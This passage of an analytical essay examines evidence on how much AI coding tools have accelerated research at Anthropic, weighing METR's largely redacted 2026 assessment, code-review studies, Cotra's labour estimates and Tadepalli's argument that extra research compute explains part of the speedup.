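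β matters much more than σ. If coding took only a third of researchers' time before AI, eight times the code gives exactly twice the research. If it took a quarter, the answer is 1.7, and if it took 70%, 4.3. The average over all of Anthropic's contributors may also include people who aren't researchers at all, such as product engineers, for whom coding probably takes up more of the day.

### How the gain could be below two

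If researchers spend half their time coding, research output doubles when useful code grows fourfold. The gain would be less than twofold only if at least half of Anthropic's eightfold increase in code were worthless or something else in the calculation were wrong.

AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In the 2025 trial, ten developers worked on tasks both with and without AI, and their changes were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long with it. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, and the basic formula then gives a gain of 2.1. But Kwa argues that wordiness can't explain most of the recent growth, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and newer models don't seem much wordier than earlier ones.

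AI probably also speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. Kwa models this by assuming that the speed-up for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up for low-stakes code. If coding time was split evenly between the two before AI, an eightfold increase in code implies that low-stakes code became 23 times as fast to write and high-stakes code less than three times. The overall gain is then 2.5. Other plausible splits give 2.3 to 2.7, or 1.8 to 2.1 after allowing for wordier code.

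Some of the new code may have almost no value for research. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete rewrite of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. If people use their time sensibly, code that AI makes 25 times as fast to write must be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as ordinary code, since they could otherwise write ordinary code by hand.

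People may not use their time sensibly, though. Kwa notes that coding with AI can be fun, which might lead researchers to do too much of it. This would undermine the whole derivation, which infers the value of code from how people divide their time. If a researcher runs ten agents for enjoyment, the formulas will overestimate how much the code is worth.

Kwa thinks these effects are unlikely to bring the gain below two, and considers 2.5 a reasonable central estimate. Others at METR disagree, and the gain could fall below two without extreme assumptions. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and half of what would remain after trimming adds nothing to research, then useful code has grown only 2.7-fold and research output 1.6-fold, which is close to Greenblatt's guess.

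### Longer days and more to review

Staff using AI at an American technology company with 200 employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without anyone asking them to, Counts reports. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, observed and interviewed staff there for eight months in 2025. The company offered everyone AI subscriptions but didn't require anyone to use them, according to ITPro. A passage that Willison (2026) quotes from the study describes people running several agents in parallel and reviving tasks they had long put off.

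The study covered only one company and didn't measure whether the additional work was worth doing. Running several agents at once could also slow researchers down, just as the Milan judges finished cases more slowly when they had too many open. Some lab researchers already work very long weeks, so if assistants lead them to work more hours, those hours may add little.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has much better data on output. It followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company for 28 months. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced a goal of doubling merged code changes per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limits. The average developer submitted 21 changes a month before the announcement and 44 in April 2026.

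Some of that increase might have happened without AI. He and colleagues compared each developer before and after adopting AI with coworkers whose use hadn't changed in the same month. By this measure, the gain was about 1.46 times by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave a gain of less than 20%, with only weak statistical evidence of any gain, but they may understate an effect that grows with use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output within nine months, though productive people may also choose to use AI more.

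The gain was 44% in newer parts of the code and only 12% in parts from before 2022, where the difference could have been due to chance. This fits the slowdown METR found on mature projects. It also suggests that Anthropic, a young company, may gain more from AI than an older company with the same tools.

Most of the additional output at this company came from developers producing more per day. They were also active on about one more day a month, but the additional days explain at most a fifth of the total gain. The share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%, so AI lengthened the working day, or at least arrived at the same time as longer days.

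Reviewers had the hardest time. The number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. A developer's changes also took roughly 12% longer to review after the developer adopted AI, probably in part because they were bigger. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review grew to cover 84% of changes.

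Reviewers elsewhere describe the same strain. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 24 developers at a large multinational software company and a survey that asked 2,590 how reviewing had changed since colleagues began writing code with AI.

| Change in reviewing | Agreed | Said the opposite |
|---|---|---|
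| Harder to keep up with the number of reviews | 56% | 22% |
| More pressure to review quickly | 42% | 13% |
| More often less thorough than they wanted | 47% | 19% |
| More mentally draining | 56% | 24% |
| More often, the author can't explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| More attention to design and purpose | 71% | 14% |

These are opinions, and only about 9% of the people invited responded. But the last two rows help explain why reviewing takes more effort. AI removes many small mistakes, so reviewers can concentrate on whether a change makes sense. That is harder to judge when the author doesn't know why the code is written that way. One participant in *The Fast and Spurious* (2025) complained that colleagues save time by generating text and code that others spend much longer correcting.

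AI can help with reviewing too. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites an experiment with over 200 engineers in which an AI assistant cut the average review duration by 23%. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 68% said AI had made their reviewing faster. Yet people who used AI for reviewing didn't find it easier to keep up, perhaps because those with the most to review are most likely to try it. If a reviewer gets twice as many changes and spends 23% less time on each, total reviewing time still rises by 54%.

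Lighter review had done no obvious damage at He and colleagues' company by April 2026. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes or have to fix more of them after merging. That could mean much of the old reviewing was unnecessary, or that some mistakes hadn't come to light yet. Someone usually notices a fault in a customer-support product fairly soon, but a fault in an experiment can look like a discovery, and a lab may not notice it until a much larger training run fails to show the same gain.

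## Why Anthropic's models began to improve faster

Faster researchers raise a lab's pace only if its models improve sooner as a result. By mid-2026, Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code and reported large gains in their own productivity, but neither is a measure of whether the models improved faster. METR spent eleven weeks at the company trying to find out, with more access than any outside group is known to have had at a frontier lab.

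### METR's access and Anthropic's redactions

METR had access to Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The company shared internal training metrics and its unreleased models' benchmark scores, and let METR question researchers about them. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR also reviewed data on training compute and staffing, read employee surveys and interviewed about 15 people. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on the company's records of their performance.

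METR controlled the methods and conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers speed up. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the debate.

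METR says readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. The main evidence that remains public is a set of index scores, which can show that models improved faster but not why.

### How much faster

Most of the METR team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said that a speedup of 1.3 times or 3 times wouldn't have surprised it. The judgement covers only tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers, so it is narrower than AP's (2026) summary that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

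The public part of the case uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace after October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how difficult the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
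| Earlier Anthropic estimate, without the newest internal models | About 1.7 times |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. A model can do unusually well on a few benchmarks by chance, which changes the slope of the line, and the interval shows how much change to expect from this. It doesn't account for METR's choice of which models to include.

Changing the assumed difficulty of the tasks tests whether a point on the index represents the same amount of progress across the whole scale. Suppose models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 19. If a point near the top of the scale represents only three quarters as much progress as a point lower down, those 19 points are equivalent to about 14 lower points, and the speedup is 1.4 times instead of 1.9. METR said most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the scores alone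 can't rule out a speedup factor barely above 1.

Adding other developers' models tests whether the change is specific to Anthropic. The lower figure of 1.4 could mean that the rest of the field sped up less. It could also mean that Anthropic was relatively slow before late 2025, which makes its later progress look faster by comparison. A company that is catching up with its rivals can double its own pace while the best model from any developer improves only a little faster than before. The comparison is also biased in the other direction if it includes Anthropic's unreleased models but not those of its rivals.

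The newest internal models help distinguish a lasting change in pace from a single jump. Suppose again that the old pace was 10 points a year. One unusually good model could add 9 points at once, after which progress would return to 10 a year. After one year, the total gain would be 19 points, the same as from a steady 19 a year, but after two years it would be 29 rather than 38. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone were consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos, but that the newer internal models are not. METR, which dated unreleased models by when most employees could use them, is more cautious. It says only that these models make a lasting change look more plausible.

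The true speedup therefore seems likely to be well above 1, but the estimate of 1.9 is much less certain than its interval implies. METR's own range of 1.3 to 3 is a better guide, though it depends partly on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

### Anthropic's threshold of twice the old pace

Whether the figure is just below or just above two matters to Anthropic because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it has set itself for handling dangerous capabilities. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

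In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version that METR read gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Benzinga reports that Anthropic had also become less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests were too easy to measure further improvement.

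Later statements put Anthropic closer to the threshold. According to Mowshowitz, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, published in the autumn, gave a speedup of at least 1.5 times. In early November, Anthropic said in its filing for a share listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thinks those models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold.

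METR's doubling doesn't necessarily meet the first condition, because METR and the policy use different baselines. METR used the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which seems to include Anthropic's slow stretch, while the policy uses Anthropic's fastest sustained pace. If that pace was 20% above METR's average, a doubling of the average would be only about 1.7 times the policy's baseline.

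### Why METR credits AI with 80%

METR had internal figures on training compute, and is confident that faster growth in it did not cause the acceleration.

METR is much less certain about the remaining causes. It credits AI with perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but thinks other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. The 80% figure is a subjective estimate. Anthropic redacted the reasons for it, and the company's staff had no consensus.

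One researcher METR interviewed said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the faster improvement.

Hiring alone probably can't explain a doubling in the pace of progress. Suppose Anthropic had twice as many researchers as its old rate of hiring would have given it, but duplicated work made them only as productive as the smaller staff working 1.4 times as fast. Overall progress would then be about 14% faster by Greenblatt's earlier formula. A few exceptional recruits might add more, as people who stress skill would expect, but the public evidence doesn't identify any such effect.

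The mix of causes plausibly changed over time. A group of new employees raises research output once, and the lab then uses up the ideas that their extra work makes available. AI assistance kept improving throughout the year, so its share of the acceleration could grow even as the overall pace stayed about the same. In that case, the 80% applies to October 2026, while the index figure is an average over the previous year. If AI contributed much less at the beginning of that year, it caused less than 80% of the year's extra progress.

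Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the further possibility that AI progress simply became easier for a while. Reinforcement learning, for example, may have opened up improvements that were unusually easy to find. In that case, the same researchers with the same tools would have made faster progress anyway, and observers could easily credit the speedup to an AI assistant introduced at the same time.

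Several forecasters had expected AI to have a much smaller effect. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's figures imply a speedup of 1.7 times from AI alone, which is roughly the result if the overall pace is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra progress. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%. They moved their forecasts much earlier in response, but a result so far outside a model's predictions is also a reason to check the measurement more closely.

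### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast, because their labour is only one input to progress. Cotra works backwards from the doubling in three steps.

1. From overall progress to methods. Suppose a lab used to make three units of progress a year, two from better methods and one from bigger training runs. Doubled progress is six units. Bigger runs still supply only one, so methods have to supply five, or 2.5 times as much as before. If methods and training compute used to contribute equally, methods would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because both the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are uncertain.
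2. From methods to labour. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiment compute. In a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, labour has to rise by the square of the increase in output if compute stays on its old path. A range of 2 to 3 therefore becomes 4 to 9.
3. From the start of the acceleration to today. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the necessary speedup is about tenfold.

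The last step is the least well supported. Suppose, with invented numbers, that methods are improving 2.5 times as fast and the next improvement is 25% harder to find than it would have been at the old pace. Research effort then has to be 2.5 × 1.25, or about 3.1, times what it would otherwise have been. Squaring that gives 9.8 times the labour. If the next improvement is 50% harder to find, the labour has to be 14 times as great.

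Tenfold here means serial labour acceleration, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved as much by hiring any number of people.

The result also depends heavily on how much faster progress actually is. The table covers only the first two steps, under the assumption that methods previously accounted for two thirds of progress.

| Pace of overall progress | Pace of improvement in methods | Labour needed, with equal weights | Labour needed, with Greenblatt's exponents |
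|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45 times | 2.1 times | 2.0 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.05 times | 4.2 times | 3.7 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 times | 6.3 times | 5.3 times |
| 3 times | 4 times | 16 times | 12 times |

None of these paces would have surprised METR, so the labour figure could be anywhere from 2 to 16 before the third step.

Cotra notes that the tenfold figure matches reports from Anthropic's staff surprisingly well. In informal Slack polls, employees voted with emoji reactions, and their average answer in October was that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

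The match is probably weaker than it looks. People who say they are 12 times as fast are most likely thinking about the work they now do with AI, including work they wouldn't have done without it. If the researcher in the earlier example, who spends half the week coding, is 12 times as fast by that measure, then coding has become 23 times as fast. The serial acceleration is then the square root of 23, or 4.8. That is half of Cotra's figure, though still enough for the 1.7-fold speedup attributed to AI, at least before the third step. People also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did.

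The growth in Anthropic's code provides another rough check. Based on that growth, Kwa's central estimate was that coding agents made researchers 2.5 times as productive in the second quarter of 2026. Under Greenblatt's formula, this would make overall progress about 1.4 times as fast. Kwa's estimate leaves out any help with work other than coding, and the models improved again before October, so it is compatible with overall progress being 1.7 times as fast by the autumn. It would be hard to reconcile with a tenfold speedup of labour unless AI had improved a great deal over the summer.

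### Did extra chips do part of the work?

Cotra's second step assumes that experiment compute stayed on its earlier trend, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it almost certainly didn't. Once AI lets researchers test more ideas, each chip available for experiments becomes more valuable, so a sensible lab will get more chips. Tadepalli points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but did not rule out faster growth in the compute used for research.

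Tadepalli combines labour and compute using Greenblatt's exponents of 0.55 and 0.45. If AI multiplies labour by K while compute stays the same, the value of one more chip rises by a factor of K^0.55. The lab then keeps adding chips until their value falls back to their cost. If the cost doesn't change, this happens when compute has also grown by a factor of K. The pace of algorithmic progress becomes:

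K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

The credit is split 55% to labour and 45% to compute. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%, and so attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute. The other 20% is left for hiring and any other factors METR had in mind.

A comment from one of METR's interviewees fits this account. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, quotes the researcher, who described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", and no longer on code.

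Tadepalli acknowledges a weakness in the calculation. Extra compute probably gets more expensive, because a lab has to buy scarce chips or take them away from training and customers. If so, the lab will add fewer chips, and AI accounts for more of the acceleration than the calculation implies. The table applies Tadepalli's reasoning to a lab whose AI makes labour eight times as productive. The last column assumes, as Tadepalli does, that labour and compute together explain 80% of the acceleration.

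| Cost of extra compute with each doubling | Growth in experiment compute | AI's share of the joint effect | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8 times | 55% | 44% |
| Rises 1.5 times | 2.7 times | 72% | 57% |
| Rises 2 times | 2.1 times | 78% | 62% |
| Rises 2.5 times | 1.8 times | 81% | 64% |

Tadepalli finds that AI's share of the joint effect reaches 80% only if the cost rises about 2.5 times with each doubling, which seems steep. But even a rise of 1.5 times per doubling increases AI's share of the whole acceleration from 44% to 57%.

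Market prices suggest an even smaller increase in cost, since rents for AI chips rose only about 30% in 2026 while Anthropic's spending grew several-fold. The true cost to the company may have risen faster than rents, because a chip moved to research no longer earns money from customers.

Anthropic's budget also gives reason to doubt that experiment compute kept up with labour. The company spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025. You finds that its total compute spending has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, spending on R&D compute would have reached about $20 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026 without any extra spending in response to AI. Tadepalli's explanation of a 1.7-fold speedup would require both labour and research compute to be about twice their old trend, which would put R&D compute at about $40 billion a year. But Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion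 a year on all its compute, including the chips that serve customers.

This comparison is crude. Research compute may have been growing more slowly than total compute, so doubling it would have taken fewer resources. Anthropic could also have moved chips from final training runs to experiments. Even so, the company probably increased experiment compute by less than Tadepalli's basic calculation requires. If compute grew only by the square root of the growth in labour, AI's share of the acceleration would be about 57%.

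Tadepalli anticipates the objection that Anthropic might have been slow to reallocate its chips. For AI to account for 80% of the joint effect, the company would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" by this, because frontier labs think constantly about how to divide up compute. The budget figures suggest that a shortage of chips would be a more likely reason for a partial adjustment.

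Other assumptions bring AI's share back down. If labour and compute are complements, Tadepalli finds that AI's share of the joint effect stays below 75% even when the cost quadruples with each doubling. The exponent on labour could also be too high. Anthropic's 2025 budget implied an exponent of at most about 0.4, which, with the same partial adjustment, would make AI's share of the acceleration about 46%. METR's estimate would hold with a much higher exponent, around 0.9, but that would require a lab to spend far more on staff than on compute.

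Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as AI's contribution. Suppose AI doubles research labour, and Anthropic doubles its experiment compute because of that. Methods then improve twice as fast. They would improve about 1.4 times as fast as before with only the extra chips, and about 1.5 times as fast with only the AI. Someone who thinks the company would never have bought the chips without the AI can reasonably credit AI with the whole doubling, and Tadepalli suggests METR may have done this. But anyone deciding whether to cap research compute needs to know how fast methods would improve with the AI but without the extra chips. Tadepalli's account makes such a cap look more effective than METR's 80% figure does.

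### Whether the acceleration can continue

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and in particular no serious shortage of experiment compute. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. Tadepalli accepts the conclusion but attributes it to Anthropic's ability to keep adding research compute. If so, METR's conclusion is a forecast about Anthropic's chip supply as much as about how well labour can replace chips.

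Davidson argues that if more labour roughly doubled the pace without compute limiting it, the strongest versions of the compute view, which Davidson has seen economists endorse, must be wrong. With equal weights and a σ of 0.5, for example, no amount of labour could make methods improve more than twice as fast, but a 1.7-fold speedup of overall progress from AI alone requires them to improve slightly faster than that.

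This argument fails if experiment compute also grew faster than before, because the lab would then have relieved the bottleneck by buying chips. It also depends on the size of the speedup. At METR's lower figure of 1.3, methods would be improving only 1.45 times as fast, which is possible even if σ is 0.5. Davidson, too, considers the result only minor evidence about compute bottlenecks, since they could still appear a little later, or when progress depends on methods that work only in larger training runs.

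### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Public records can't replace Anthropic's data, but the company can't redact them. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR used public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to look for a change since language models arrived. Such records avoid the problems of benchmark scales, but the number of discoveries also depends on how many people are looking and how soon they publish. A burst of newly discovered software flaws could come from better models or from more people using the models. These records also show what finished models can do for other fields, not how quickly a lab produces the next model.

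The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, is closer to a lab's own work. In an April note, METR sorts the contributions by whether people or agents made them. Because the target stays the same, a new record has to come from a better method or better code, so the contest separates algorithmic progress from bigger training runs, which AECI can't do. If agents accounted for most of the time saved while the number of human contestants stayed level, that would be good evidence that AI is the cause.

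But a contestant can try many ideas with little compute, because the model trains in minutes. The contest therefore leaves out the chip shortage that Tadepalli thinks matters, as well as methods that help only at scale. Contestants can also use as many chips as they like to search for improvements, so records could come faster because of more experiments as well as better assistants.

Evidence from other labs gives some reason to doubt that faster progress on benchmarks means equally fast progress in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from index scores with data on AI performance inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the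 extrapolation predicted.

Differences between the tasks could explain much of the gap in length. The difference in growth is harder to dismiss, because METR's finding is also about growth. None of this directly contradicts METR, since it limited its claim to well-specified tasks and Naam's data come from other companies. But a similar gap at Anthropic would mean its models became useful for research more slowly than their AECI scores rose.

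### The data that would decide it

Anthropic already holds most of the figures that could settle how much of the acceleration AI caused. The most useful would be these:

- Experiment compute for each quarter since 2024, separate from final training runs and from the chips that run agents. If it stayed on its old trend, Tadepalli's explanation fails. If it was twice the trend or more, METR's 80% is too high as a measure of what AI did without extra chips.
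- The efficiency of old and new training methods at the same scale. Anthropic could train equally large models with its methods from October 2024, 2025 and 2026. This would show directly whether methods improved faster, without relying on the spacing of points on an index.
- The number of researchers on each team and the dates they joined. If hiring was the main cause, teams that grew should have sped up much more than teams that stayed the same size.
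- The time that experiments spend waiting for chips. A growing queue would suggest that labour had outrun compute and that the next gains from AI will be smaller.

Anthropic has published a snapshot of how it allocates compute and how much of its research AI performs. Attributing the faster improvement to research compute would require the same figures for earlier years, to show whether that compute grew faster than before.

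Even with complete records, it would be hard to distinguish the effects of better models, more chips and new staff, because all three arrived at about the same time. A randomized trial could separate them. When Anthropic has a new internal model, it could give a randomly chosen half of its research teams access immediately and the other half access six weeks later, while keeping every team's share of compute the same. It could then count how many of each group's findings hold up in a larger test. Teams would learn from each other, which would make AI's effect look smaller than it was, and the company would have to accept slower work from half of its researchers for six weeks. Repeating the trial with extra compute for some teams would also show how much the benefit of a better model depends on having more chips to use with it.
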